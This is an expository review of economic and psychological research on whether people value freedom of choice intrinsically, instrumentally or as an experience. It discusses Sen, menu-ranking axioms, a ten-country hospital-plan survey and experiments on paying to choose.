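# Do people value freedom of choice, or only choice within limits set by others?

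## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Freedom of choice means having several options and being able to take any of them without another person preventing it. People tend to say they want it, but they also spend much of the day choosing from options that somebody else selected, such as the dishes on a menu or the videos at the top of a feed, and mostly they don't mind. Economists, philosophers and psychologists disagree about what people value in having a choice, and experiments can test the different predictions their accounts make.

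A diner given a menu of six dishes rarely complains that there aren't sixty. But if the waiter then crosses off the fish, she may well object, or at least ask why, even if she dislikes fish and was never going to order it. Shoppers react similarly. *Choice freedom*, a review of consumer research by Botti, Iyengar and McGill (2022), reports that when items run out, customers grow less satisfied with a supplier and switch stores more, even if the missing items were not their favourites. This is weaker evidence than the diner's case would be, because an item that isn't a customer's favourite can still be a useful second choice.

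Every choice has limits. A restaurant menu depends on the season and the size of the kitchen, so a diner who objects to it can hardly be objecting to limits as such. Limits differ in who set them, whether the chooser knows about them, and whether she can change the options or leave. If there is no fish because a storm kept the boats in harbour, nobody has interfered with the diner's choice, but a waiter who steers her towards the lamb to earn a bonus has. If the owner dropped the fish last month and printed new menus, she won't know that an option was removed. She can also ask for an omelette or walk out, while a hospital patient offered the same six dishes may be able to do neither.

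A person's option set, or menu, is the set of alternatives she can actually choose among at a given moment. A designed choice is a choice among options that someone else selected, ordered or limited, whether or not the chooser knows it. The term does not imply blame. Choosing from the six-dish menu is a designed choice, and a chef who leaves off his worst dishes helps the diners.

In *Freedom of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1987) distinguished negative freedom, the absence of restraints imposed by other people or the state, from positive freedom, what a person can actually choose to do or achieve. A man who goes hungry because wages are low, though nobody stopped him from looking for better pay, may have full negative freedom but very little positive freedom. The definition at the top of this section draws on both, since it requires several alternatives and no interference from other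 people. The crossed-off fish would be a very minor example of one person deliberately violating another's freedom, which Sen argued that someone who cares about positive freedom can still find especially obnoxious.

### The value of a menu

Standard economic theory gives the diner no grounds for complaint. Write u(x) for how much she likes dish x, and V(S) for what the whole menu S is worth to her. If choice has only instrumental value, meaning value because it leads to a better result, then

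V(S) = the largest u(x) among the dishes x in S.

On the standard view, a menu is worth exactly as much as its best dish. If the lamb is the best dish, removing everything else leaves the menu's value unchanged. Sen pointed out that, on this view, a consumer who loses every option but her favourite is just as well off as before. If choice also has intrinsic value, meaning value beyond any better result that choosing brings, she has lost something.

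Sen's best example is fasting. A person who fasts and a person who starves may both eat nothing, but the one who fasts could have eaten. If someone takes away the food, he can no longer fast, so he loses something even though he was not going to eat it. Sen suggested writing the choice of x from set S as x/S, so that lamb chosen from six dishes and lamb chosen when it is the only dish count as different things.

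This repair makes it harder to test whether choices are consistent. Economists usually expect a consistent chooser who picks x from a large set to pick x again from any smaller set that still contains it. But if x chosen from S (x/S) and x chosen from T (x/T) count as different options, the rule no longer excludes any choice, as Sen conceded. A theory that treats every option as new whenever the menu changes can fit almost any behaviour, so a claim that choice has intrinsic value needs a stricter test.

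*Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) tests whether people value freedom of choice for its own sake. Participants see two menus, A and B, and say which gives more freedom of choice, which contains the best single option, and which is better overall. A participant shows that she values freedom intrinsically if she says that A gives more freedom, that B's best option is at least as good as A's, and that A is still better overall. For example, she might prefer apples to oranges but rank a menu with both fruits above a menu with only the apple. The evidence is stronger if she ranks a menu of three mediocre options above a menu with a single option that she likes better than any of them.

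### Autonomy and the feeling of choosing

Psychologists start with the person choosing rather than the options. Their most influential framework is self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from studies in the 1970s of why people do things for enjoyment and what undermines that enjoyment. The theory names three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness (the need to belong). It predicts that people whose surroundings support these needs will be better motivated and feel better. In *We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True*, Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues (2022) reviewed 60 meta-analyses and found broad support for the links between these needs and well-being, though a founder of the theory led the review. Autonomy here means acting from reasons and values one endorses, along with the felt need to be the source of one's own actions. *Self-regulation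 and the problem of human autonomy* (2006) defines its opposite as regulation without self-endorsement. The number of options is not part of either definition. Botti and colleagues cite research on Chinese adolescents who followed their parents' advice and felt no lack of autonomy, so long as they valued the advice and did not feel forced. Conversely, a person who can see forty phone contracts but is told by her boss which to sign has plenty of options and little autonomy. If Deci and Ryan are right, a designed choice can be fully autonomous when the chooser endorses the limits.

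Autonomy is also different from the sense of agency, the feeling that one's own action produced an outcome. Botti and colleagues give the example of a television game show in which a contestant picks one of three doors and wins whatever is behind it. The choice is entirely his, but if the door opens on a goat, he is unlikely to feel that he controlled the result. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, divides agency into the experiences of making a decision, moving one's body, and causing an effect in the world. For the diner, these would be deciding on lamb, pointing at the menu, and getting lamb. If the kitchen was sending lamb to every table that night, she made a decision but it had no effect. Kong argues that researchers have neglected the decision level, and that generative AI makes this neglect more serious because it can influence a person while she is still deciding.

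### Three hypotheses

These distinctions allow three rival accounts of the diner.

Under the freedom hypothesis, people value freedom of choice itself. They care about what they could have done and whether anyone stopped them, even when they would have done the same thing anyway. Under the experience hypothesis, people value the experience of looking over the options, picking one, and feeling that the choice was theirs. A well-designed set of options can provide all of this. Under the results hypothesis, people value good results, and they like to choose because they usually know their own tastes better than someone choosing for them would.

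| What happens | Freedom hypothesis | Experience hypothesis | Results hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Someone removes an option nobody would take | The chooser counts it as a loss | No loss while enough remains to feel like a choice | No loss |
| (b) Choosing costs money and brings no better result | She pays something for the power to decide | She pays, and would pay as much for a choice that only feels real | She does not pay |
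| (c) The choice secretly changes nothing | On finding out, she feels wronged even if the result was good | She is as happy as with a real choice until she finds out | She minds only if the result was worse than she could have had |
| (d) She learns who set the limits | She minds limits that a person imposed more than limits that nature imposed | She minds if the knowledge spoils the feeling of choosing | She minds if it is bad news about the options |

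All of these tests are less clear-cut than they look in the table. In (a), the option must be one that nobody would take. A diner who books on Monday for Friday may not know what she will feel like eating, so keeping the fish as an option is a kind of insurance, which the results hypothesis can explain. In (b), the experimenter has to hold the results equal, since people will pay to choose if choosing gets them something better.

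Case (c) can distinguish the three hypotheses only after somebody tells the chooser that her choice has no effect. Until then, all three allow her to be content, because she believes that her choice matters. Even after she is told, the experience hypothesis can explain some disappointment, since a person who knows that the buttons do nothing may stop enjoying pressing them, but a complaint about last week's choice, which she enjoyed at the time, is harder for it to explain.

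For (d), Sen imagined preferring *The Times* to every other newspaper until the government insisted that people read nothing else. He might then pick a different paper or, if the government ruled that out too, perhaps read none. The freedom hypothesis could explain this, and psychologists call the urge to restore a threatened freedom reactance. But a reader who cares only about results could do the same, because a government that forbids the competition has given him a good reason to distrust the paper it allows. A fair test has to hold the quality of the options fixed, let the chooser see that quality, and vary only who limits the choice.

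### Why the measures disagree

Researchers have three main ways to find out what people value, and the results often conflict. They can ask people how satisfied they are, measure how much they will pay, or watch what they do.

Watching behaviour prevents people from just saying the respectable thing, but one action can have several motives. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, had people play a computer game with three rooms behind three doors. Each player had 100 clicks. A click inside any room paid about three cents on average, and a click on another door moved the player there and paid nothing. For one group, the doors always stayed available. For the other, a door shrank with every click made elsewhere and disappeared for good if left unvisited for 15 clicks. Players with shrinking doors switched rooms 16.70 times on average, against 7.47 for the others, and gave up 14% of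 their possible earnings, against 8%.

Some of that switching made sense, because the players had to find out what the rooms paid. But in a second experiment Shin and Ariely told some players that the average payoffs were identical, and the threat of disappearance had much the same effect. So people do spend money to keep options that interest them little, which seems to favour the freedom hypothesis. Shin and Ariely, however, read their last experiment as initial evidence for an aversion to loss rather than a desire for flexibility. This matters for the diner because she saw the fish removed. If the menu had never listed it, she would have had the same five dishes and no loss to feel. An experiment on case (a) should therefore include both a menu that loses a dish and one that never listed it.

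*Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* describes a simpler behavioural test with two stages. The subject decides whether to enter a stage where she can choose between two actions or one where she must perform the action she is given. Humans, rats, pigeons and monkeys all prefer the free stage. Curiosity or a wish to explore options for later use might explain this. *Distinguishing between intrinsic and instrumental sources of the value of choice* reports two experiments, each with 100 people, that varied how strongly choices affected outcomes in order to narrow down the explanations. The experiments measured this effect by mutual information, which is how much one can learn about the outcome by knowing the choice. It is zero when the choice changes nothing. Participants showed a marked preference for choosing.

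Willingness to pay measures how strong the preference for choice is. In an online experiment with real money, Feldhaus and colleagues estimated the average intrinsic value of choice at 8.9% of the money participants had to work with. Such a price reflects what people expect to get from choosing, before they know the outcome.

Those expectations can be wrong. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, studied photography students choosing which of their prints to keep. The students thought that a chance to change their minds later would not affect how much they liked the prints, but those who had the chance liked their prints less. Most participants wanted the chance anyway. Botti and Iyengar (2004) found that people expected to be more satisfied if they chose for themselves. They were right when the options were attractive, but when the options were unattractive, people who had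 not chosen were happier with what they got. In experiments with money by DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, reported in *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice*, having a choice raised satisfaction with gains but had no effect on satisfaction with losses.

People may value the freedom they ask for even when it makes them less satisfied. One person might want the power to revise a decision, enjoy the prints less because of it, and still think the trade worthwhile. Another might have forecast badly and would give the power up if she knew its effect. Researchers can't distinguish these two people by their satisfaction scores. Warning people about the drawbacks first helps, and Botti and colleagues report that people still prefer more choice after such warnings. They attribute this to a rule of thumb, "choice is better", which usually works but which people also apply where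 it doesn't. This complicates all three hypotheses, because a habit people learned because choosing brings good results could look just like an intrinsic value in any single experiment.

Satisfaction has other weaknesses as a measure. More options can lower it (choice overload), and a person may be content with six dishes because she gave up wanting a seventh long ago (an adaptive preference). Researchers also have no settled way to measure the feeling of having been in control. They can ask people directly or use indirect signs, such as the tendency to perceive less time between a voluntary action and its effect than between two events the person did not cause. Kong notes that the direct and indirect measures often do not correlate, so they may not be measuring the same thing.

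It also matters whom a menu of options is for and who limits it. Ferreira and colleagues asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of hospitals on behalf of two other people. More than 80% showed at least once that they valued freedom for its own sake. That is a low bar across 15 comparisons, and the rate of 48% in cases where the test applied is more informative. An earlier laboratory experiment by Le Lec and Tarroux, which Ferreira and colleagues discuss, found nearly the reverse, with people valuing a menu less than its best item alone. The participants in that experiment were judging menus for their own use, and Ferreira and colleagues think a fear of picking the wrong thing can explain the result. Those participants also imposed the limits on themselves, whereas the hospital limits came from outside. People might welcome a limit they set themselves and still resent the same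 limit when someone else sets it.

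## How people judge the freedom a set of options gives

A menu of six dishes gives a diner more freedom of choice than the same menu with one dish removed. It is less obvious whether two excellent dishes give her more freedom than five dull ones. Economists have proposed many rules for ranking menus by the freedom they give, and a few researchers have tested which rules people follow.

Under economists' standard rule, called the indirect-utility rule, a set of options is worth exactly as much as the best option in it. Sen objects that this ignores the other options, and his objection concerns what he calls the opportunity aspect of freedom.

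Sen separates the opportunity aspect of freedom from the process aspect, which concerns how a choice came about. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010), a survey of the field, illustrates the process aspect with Jill, a new graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. In different versions, she becomes a teacher because her society has already ruled out engineering for women, because a village chief pressures her, or because an official chooses for her. Even if she would have chosen teaching anyway, there is something wrong with how the choice was made. The formal rules mostly deal with opportunity, so their results don't depend on who set the options.

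### Counting the options

Suppose we know nothing about what the diner likes. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three axioms that each sound harmless:

- Any two menus with a single dish give the same freedom, because neither gives any choice.
- A menu of two different dishes gives more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Adding the same new dish to two menus never changes which of them gives more freedom.

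Only one ranking satisfies all three. Take a menu of fish and lamb and a menu of beef and duck. Fish alone equals beef alone by the first axiom, so if we add lamb to both, fish and lamb equals beef and lamb by the third. In the same way, lamb alone equals duck alone, so beef and lamb equals beef and duck. The two original menus are therefore equal, and swapping one dish at a time gives the same result for any two menus of the same length. Longer menus always win. Fish and lamb beats fish alone by the second axiom, so fish, lamb and beef beats fish and beef by the third. All that matters in the end is the number of dishes. (Empowerment, a measure from machine learning, is a similar count of the future states a person can reliably bring about.)

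Pattanaik and Xu called counting a naive principle, and their theorem is at least as good an argument against its third axiom as it is for counting. The axiom is hard to accept when options resemble each other. A menu with only lamb and a menu with only fish may offer equal freedom, but if the kitchen adds a second, nearly identical lamb dish to both, the fish menu now offers a real choice and the lamb menu hardly does.

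Sen objected that counting options ignores how good they are. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, a menu with one rotten apple ranks equally with a menu with one good apple. On Sen's view, freedom means being able to do and be things that a person values and has reason to value, so a rotten apple shouldn't count.

It is hard to decide which options are worthless. If we count only the dishes the diner would order, we return to the indirect-utility rule, and the fish adds no freedom. One compromise is to count the dishes a reasonable person might prefer. This includes the fish and excludes the rotten apple, but somebody has to decide what is reasonable. Foster notes that without such a judgement, and without counting options, we can rank two menus only when one contains everything on the other, which leaves most pairs unranked.

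### Options as insurance

For the diner who books on Monday for Friday, a long menu is insurance. The economist David Kreps modelled this preference for flexibility in 1979. Call each way her tastes might turn out a state, s. Then

V(A) = the sum over all states s of the largest u_s(x) among the options x in A,

where u_s(x) is what option x would be worth to her in state s, multiplied by the chance of that state.

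Suppose option x pays 10 in one of two equally likely states and nothing in the other, while option y does the reverse. Each option alone is worth 5 on average. Having both is worth 5 + 5 = 10, because a person who chooses after learning the state can always take the option that pays.

This value is purely instrumental. If she already knew the state, the right option alone would be worth 10, as much as the pair. If she had to pick before finding out, the pair would be worth only 5. So the extra 5 comes entirely from the better result she gets by choosing after she knows what she wants, and an option that isn't best in any state adds nothing.

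Foster points out that if every possible ordering of preferences is equally likely, a probability-weighted version of this rule can reduce to counting options, as Pattanaik and Xu do. Someone who counts options may therefore have no idea what the chooser will want. To show that that person values freedom for its own sake, an experimenter has to offer options that nobody would want under any circumstances.

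### Limits people choose for themselves

All of these rules agree that an extra option never makes a menu worse. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who disagrees. In the morning she would rather have a vegetarian lunch than a hamburger, but she knows that she will crave the hamburger at noon. She may go to a vegetarian restaurant just to avoid seeing it on the menu. Let u(x) be how good an option looks to her in the morning and v(x) how tempting it is at lunchtime. Then

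V(A) = the largest u(x) + v(x) in A, minus the largest v(y) in A.

Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 6 and v = 3. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10, and one with only the hamburger is worth (6 + 3) − 3 = 6. If the menu has both, she orders the vegetarian dish, because 10 + 0 is more than 6 + 3, but resisting the hamburger lowers the menu's value by 3, to 7. If her craving for the hamburger is stronger, say v = 5, she orders it, because 6 + 5 is more than 10, and the menu with both dishes is worth 6, the same as the hamburger alone.

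Gul and Pesendorfer's model assumes set betweenness, which means that merging two menus can't produce one that is better than the better menu or worse than the worse one. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that this excludes some plausible kinds of temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer had acknowledged that temptations might add up. For example, a person who can resist chips or cake alone might find a table with both worse than a table with only one.

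The formula gives the woman a gain of 3 whether she picks the vegetarian restaurant herself or her husband books it without asking. But when she picks it, she could have gone elsewhere, so she still had the hamburger among her options that morning. Ferreira and colleagues made this point in an earlier version of their paper, where they said that people who choose their own menus keep their freedom overall. The husband also has to guess her tastes, and if she had wanted a hamburger since breakfast, he has removed her best option.

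Some people restrict their own options. In a 2018 laboratory experiment by Séverine Toussaert, which Ferreira and colleagues describe, more than a quarter of the subjects preferred menus without the tempting option, which is evidence that they wanted help with self-control.

### Comparing hospital plans

Ferreira and colleagues designed their hospital survey partly to find out which of these rules people use. They ran it in March 2021 in Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants read about Mr Green and Mr Yellow, two identical men who each need a low-risk operation and four days in hospital. Their insurance plans cover different hospitals. The doctors are equally good everywhere, but the hospitals differ in the quality of their other staff and in comfort, each rated from 1% to 100%.

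Participants compared the men's plans 15 times and each time answered the three questions about freedom, the best option and overall value. The table shows the answers for five of the comparisons. A hospital marked 80/75 scores 80% for staff and 75% for comfort.

| Shorter plan | Longer plan | Longer plan gives more freedom | Longer plan is better overall | Shorter plan is better overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
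| 80/75 | the same, plus 71/89 | 78.6% | 60.0% | 7.8% |
| 70/90, 71/89 | the same, plus 68/88 | 66.9% | 40.7% | 14.5% |
| 70/90, 71/89 | the same, plus 20/30 | 55.2% | 24.6% | 27.6% |
| 80/75, 95/95 | the same, plus 71/89 | 67.6% | 25.2% | 10.5% |
| 81/92 | 70/70, 50/71, 72/65 | 68.5% | 15.9% | 72.5% |

Most participants said a longer list of hospitals gives more freedom, even if the extra hospital is terrible. Quality mattered much more when they judged which plan was better. In the last row, 68.5% said three mediocre hospitals gave more freedom than one good one, but only 15.9% thought the three made the better plan.

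Ferreira and colleagues then matched each participant to whichever of 23 rules best fitted their answers, allowing for random mistakes. When judging freedom, 68% followed a rule that ranks plans mainly by size, including 38% who followed the plain count. Only 11% followed rules based on the best hospital. For overall value, no type of rule fitted most participants: 37% followed rules based on the best hospital, 16% followed rules based on what a reasonable patient might prefer, and another 16% went mainly by size. The most common single rule was the indirect-utility rule, which only 14% followed. Participants were also less consistent when judging overall value, answering as if at random about 30% of the time, compared with 21% for freedom.

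The pattern was similar across countries, but the share of people who judged freedom by the size of the set ranged from 57% in Japan and China to 81% in Portugal, after adjustment for differences between the samples.

The answers also test Pattanaik and Xu's axioms. Under the first axiom, a plan with a single 80/80 hospital and a plan with a single 60/60 hospital give equal freedom. In that comparison, 55% of participants agreed, but 42% said that the man with the better hospital had more freedom, which is consistent with Sen's objection. The answers fit the third axiom better. Participants compared an 80/80 hospital with a 70/90 hospital, once on their own and twice with one or two further hospitals added to both plans. Each time, between 63% and 72% called the two plans equally free.

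The test for intrinsic value applies only when the freer plan's best hospital is no better than the other plan's, which happened in 7.15 of the 15 comparisons on average. Participants preferred the plan they considered freer in 3.42 of these, which is the 48% mentioned earlier. Among participants who faced the test, 85% preferred the freer plan at least once and 58% at least three times. In most of these cases, the two plans tied for the best hospital. When the freer plan's best hospital was worse, participants preferred that plan only 27% of the time.

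A patient who cares about comfort might want the 71/89 hospital, so a desire for flexibility, as in Kreps's model, can explain the first row of the table. It can't explain the second, because a 68/88 hospital is worse than a 70/90 hospital in both respects and no reasonable patient would pick it. Ferreira and colleagues found that, in the comparisons flexibility could not explain, participants still chose the freer plan in 40% of relevant cases.

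The comparison with the 20/30 hospital is weaker evidence than it looks. In it, 49% of the relevant answers passed the test, and Ferreira and colleagues argue that nobody could want such a hospital for practical reasons, such as being close to home. But the test depends on which plan the participant called freer, and 15% of participants chose the shorter one. About 1,660 people passed, while only about 1,200 people in the whole sample preferred the longer plan. So more than a quarter of those who passed preferred the shorter plan and said that it gave more freedom.

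Those people may really think that a terrible hospital reduces a patient's freedom. But a participant who doesn't value freedom would also pass the test by using "freer" to mean "better", and some participants seem to have used the word this way, since 42% called a single good hospital freer than a single bad one. The survey also always asked about freedom just before overall value, on the same screen, which may have reminded people to give freedom some weight. These problems probably make the 48% figure too high, but they don't explain why 41% of all participants thought that a useless 68/88 hospital improved the plan.

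### Paying for a choice of websites

*On Attitudes to Choice* (Le Lec and Tarroux, 2020) reports the earlier laboratory experiment with the contrary result. Le Lec and Tarroux both later worked on the hospital survey. Their 72 subjects, almost all undergraduates in Rennes, had to spend the last 30 minutes of the session at a laboratory computer. The only entertainment was one of four websites, those of the newspaper *Le Monde* and the television channels TF1, M6 and Arte.

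Before the 30 minutes began, each subject put a price on every possible menu of these sites, from one site to all four. The computer then drew a menu and a price at random. If the subject had valued the menu above that price, she picked one site from it and browsed. Otherwise she took the money and sat in front of a blank screen. This gave subjects a good reason to state what each menu was worth to them.

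Subjects valued the average menu at €2.20, about 45 cents less than the best site on it. The full study is in Le Lec's *Essais en économie expérimentale et comportementale* (2019), which also reports gaps of about 26 and 32 cents based on two other estimates of the best site's value. For the menu of all four sites, the gap was between 53 and 77 cents. About half of the subjects valued menus below their best site on average, while 25–30% valued them above it.

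Some of this may be a statistical illusion. If people state their values a little carelessly, the highest value they state will often be too high, so the best site looks better than it is. Le Lec and Tarroux therefore identified each subject's favourite site from the prices of the menus that contained it instead, and still found that menus lost value as they got longer.

The result is hard to reconcile with most of the theories. In Kreps's model, an extra site can never lower a menu's value. Temptation might explain why somebody would pay to avoid TF1, but it doesn't easily explain why adding even the highbrow Arte lowered a menu's value. Fear of regret doesn't fit either, because people should regret passing up a good site more than a poor one, yet adding poor sites lowered the price more.

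Le Lec and Tarroux think two explanations are possible. One is that people fear making a bad decision when the time comes. This fear could explain the whole gap only if people had very little confidence in themselves. If the best site is worth €3 and the other €1, a subject who prices the pair at €2.40 must expect to pick the wrong site 30% of the time. In all 16 cases where a subject chose from a menu of two or more sites, she took the one she had valued most. At a 30% error rate, 16 choices without a mistake would happen about once in 300 attempts. But people can fear mistakes that they don't make, and 16 choices are not many.

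The other explanation is that people roughly price the menu as a whole, at something like a weighted average of its sites, without thinking ahead to the moment of choosing. This fits the finding that people valued a menu less than its best site but more than the average of its sites. If this explanation is correct, the low prices are better evidence of how people price unfamiliar bundles than of whether they dislike freedom.

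### Choosing for oneself and for others

The hospital survey differed from the website experiment in having no real stakes and in whom the menus were for. *Freedom of choice or paternalism?*, a conference paper by Le Lec and Tarroux, tested the second difference directly. Subjects chose between menus for themselves in one treatment and for somebody else in another. When choosing for others, they tended to offer the larger menu even if the extra option would not make the other person more satisfied. When choosing for themselves, they were more willing to take the smaller menu if they were unlikely to use the extra option. So a good part of the disagreement probably comes from whom the menu is for, since people who give someone else a longer list don't have to do the work of choosing from it.

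However, people sometimes restrict other people's options. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) let some participants decide which options others would have when choosing between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. These participants often removed the smaller, earlier payments, even when they could have given advice instead, and believed that they were helping. They seemed to be steering others towards their own ideals.

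Fear of mistakes also plays a part. In the *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) experiments, participants who could restrict other people's choices involving a lottery did so over 60% less often when the chooser was fully informed about the odds. The same worry may explain why 28% of participants in the hospital survey preferred the plan without the 20/30 hospital, since a patient who didn't read the ratings might end up at that hospital.

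The size of the menus explains less. No plan had more than three hospitals and no menu had more than four websites, so the students can't have marked menus down because of the problems of very large assortments. Going from one option to two might be special, because it turns no choice into some choice, and in the first row of the table 60% of participants preferred the plan with a second hospital. But the students in Rennes, if anything, valued pairs of websites less than the better site alone.

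The same person may also welcome choice in some cases and not in others. *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences* reports an experiment in which people's attitudes to choice varied from menu to menu, depending on their preferences over the options. The diner might want both fish and lamb on the menu when she can't decide between them, but find the fish a nuisance when she already knows she wants lamb.

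No participant in the hospital survey or the website experiment lost an option just before choosing, so neither study shows how people react when a company or a government removes some of their options.

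## What people give up in order to choose for themselves

If a diner values ordering for herself, she should be willing to accept a slightly worse dinner to do it. Psychologists and economists have tested this by letting people either decide for themselves or be assigned an outcome, then increasing what they must give up to decide. On average, people give up something, often about a tenth of what they stand to win, but they don't reliably end up happier with what they get.

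### The two-stage task

Voss and Homzie popularised the two-stage test with rats. In a version for people, which Munuera and colleagues report in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, each round goes like this:

1. The participant sees two coloured squares and picks one. One square stands for "free" and the other for "forced".
2. Two abstract images appear. If she picked "free", she can take either image. If she picked "forced", a grey marker points to one image, and pressing the key for the other does nothing.
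3. A large green euro sign appears if the image pays out.

If the forced image pays out 75% of the time, so does the better of the two free images, while the other free image pays out 25% of the time. Choosing freely can therefore match the odds of the forced image but never beat them, and a participant who picks the wrong free image by mistake has worse odds. Participants practise both routes dozens of times before the test, so they know roughly how often each image pays out.

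*The Inherent Reward of Choice* (Leotti and Delgado, 2011) used a simpler design. As DeCaro and colleagues describe it, participants opened one of two boxes worth $0, $50 or $100. On half the trials they picked the box, and on the rest the computer told them which one to open. A symbol at the start of each trial showed which kind it was. Participants preferred the symbol for choice trials, even though both kinds paid the same. That symbol also produced more activity in the ventral striatum, a part of the brain involved in motivation and reward. A learned preference for choosing could explain both results.

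In a second task, 64% of Leotti and Delgado's participants preferred a box that led to another choice over a box that paid out directly. They gave up nothing by choosing, though, so even a very weak preference would have been enough to produce this result.

### Raising the price

In their first experiment, Munuera and colleagues also attached no penalty to choosing. Their 58 participants picked "free" on 64% of trials, and that share hardly changed whether the best images paid out half of the time, three quarters of the time or always. When the best images always paid out, participants could lose only by choosing for themselves. They won 98.9% of their free trials and 100% of their forced ones.

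A second experiment, with 36 new participants, increased how much people gave up by choosing for themselves. The better free image gave a reward 75% of the time throughout, while the forced image improved from 75% to 85% and then 95%. The share of "free" picks fell from 68% to 49% and then 39%. Even at 95%, 32 of the 36 participants picked "free" at least once. Someone who picks "free" 39% of the time at that stage, and always takes the better image, wins 87% of the time when she could have won 95%.

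From a curve fitted to these data, Munuera and colleagues estimated that the average participant would be indifferent when the forced image paid out 88% of the time. The price of choice is then

(0.88 − 0.75) / 0.75 = 0.17, or about 17%.

This figure is rough. The raw share had already dropped to 49% when the forced image paid 85%, and a straight line between the first two shares crosses 50% just below 85%, which would put the amount people give up at about 13%.

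Also, the rewards that participants gave up were green euro signs rather than money. Everyone received €40. The experimenters had told them that €10 was a bonus for performing every trial correctly, and most said that this motivated them, but no missed reward cost them a known amount. Munuera and colleagues expect that most people would lose the preference if each success paid enough.

### Curiosity, luck and habit

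Participants favoured "free" from the start of the test and kept favouring it, and in the block with the lowest rewards the preference grew. If they had picked "free" out of curiosity or to keep testing the images, the preference should have faded once they knew what the images paid. They also weren't simply looking for variety, because when one free image always paid and the other never did, they took the same image nearly every time but still picked "free" on 66% of trials.

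Biased learning is a subtler possibility. Suppose two free images and one forced image each pay half the time, and she has tried each ten times. By luck, one free image may have paid six times and the other four, while the forced image paid five times. If she values each route by its best image, she puts "free" at 0.6 and "forced" at 0.5, although neither is better. Q-learning, a standard machine learning method, has this bias because it values a situation by the action that looks best. But when one free image always pays and the other never does, luck plays no part. Both routes are then worth exactly 1, so this bias can't explain the 66%.

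The same result counts against the idea that people talk themselves into liking whatever they chose, since they seem to do so only after close decisions.

People may also think they are luckier when they choose. Kool (2013) found that participants rated their odds of winning higher on gambles they had picked than on identical gambles the experimenters had imposed. Participants in the second experiment by Munuera and colleagues didn't make this mistake. They estimated the better free image's odds at 70–73%, close to the true 75%, and judged free and forced images about equally well.

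About 28% of the participants in the first experiment behaved as if they gave extra weight to the worst image they could pick. Most of them preferred "free" when the images were equally good, but they avoided it as the gap between the images widened, even though they rarely or never picked the bad one. The students in Rennes, who marked down menus of websites even though they never picked the wrong site, may also have feared the worst option.

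These results could still reflect habit, because people may apply the rule that choice is better even in a task where choosing doesn't help. In *Choosing to choose or not*, Shoval, Karsh and Eitam (2022) tried to separate this habit from the pleasure of choosing. Students opened 50 pairs of boxes by their own choice and 50 on the computer's instructions, and received the same sequence of points both ways. About 83% then said they would rather choose in a third round. Students had enjoyed choosing more than following instructions (6.5 against 5.0 on a nine-point scale in the first experiment), but didn't think it had won them more points. The difference in enjoyment modestly predicted who wanted to choose again.

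Other participants answered the question before opening any boxes, and 72% of them wanted to choose. So most of the preference existed before anyone could enjoy the task, which is consistent with habit, and experience added about ten percentage points. In a further experiment, participants had to keep remembering their last score while they opened boxes. They no longer enjoyed choosing more than obeying, but 66% still preferred to choose. The preference disappeared only among participants told to choose as randomly as possible, 45% of whom wanted to choose again. Picking a box seems to have little appeal for people who can't consult their own preferences.

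These majorities also include people who hardly care. When Shoval and colleagues let 44 participants say they were indifferent, 17 did. Of the other 27, 85% preferred to choose, so only about half of the 44 actively wanted a choice.

### When choosing gives less control

If people pick "free" because they want control, they should pick it less often when it gives them less control. Munuera and colleagues tested this in a third experiment with the 36 people from the second. The computer swapped the image a participant had picked for the other one on 0%, 15% or 30% of trials. Every image gave a reward 75% of the time, so what participants picked could not affect their chance of getting one.

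With no swaps, participants picked "free" on 69% of trials. That share was 2.4 percentage points lower with 15% swaps and 5.4 points lower with 30%, but there were too few participants to be sure whether swaps reduced it. A 2022 preprint, *Choice seeking is motivated by the intrinsic need for personal control*, presented almost the same numbers as a progressive decline. The published article, which has a more modest title, describes the decline as not significant. It does report that, as swaps became more common, participants who had just taken the forced route were less likely to return to the free one.

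After a swap, participants also tended to stick with their original image whether or not they had won. Munuera and colleagues suggest that they were trying to hold on to control, but they may have decided that those trials didn't count. A button that works 70% of the time still gives a good deal of control, so a sharper test needs a choice that does nothing. *Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice* compares real with illusory control in tasks that take physical effort.

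### Betting on oneself

A diner may insist on ordering for herself because she thinks she chooses better than the waiter. If she is wrong, she gets a worse meal because she was overconfident, not because she values freedom of choice. To separate these two motives, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), in *The Control Premium*, asked people for their beliefs before offering them any control.

Each participant, usually a student, looked at twenty logic questions for 15 seconds each. She would later have to answer ten of them, and a partner would have to answer the other ten. She estimated the chance that each question would be answered correctly. Then she made ten choices between two bets. One paid $20 if she got a particular question right, and the other paid $20 if her partner got a different question right. The screen showed only her own earlier estimates.

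Because the experimenters drew the questions at random, people with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would have backed themselves half the time. Participants backed themselves 59.9% of the time, but would have done so only 56.3% of the time if they had followed their stated beliefs to earn the most money. Overconfidence therefore explains about two thirds of the excess, and a preference for control explains the rest. This preference showed most when it cost participants little in expected earnings. When the two estimates were within ten points of each other, they backed themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with the 53.8% that their beliefs justified.

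Owens and colleagues estimated that people would pay an average of between $0.62 and $1.19 a bet for control, which is 8–15% of what a bet earned. These figures come from the working paper, and the 2014 article gives different percentages for the choices. People varied a lot. By the stricter of two methods, 45 of the 69 people who behaved as if they had a fixed price had a price of zero, 18 would pay for control, and 6 would pay to avoid it.

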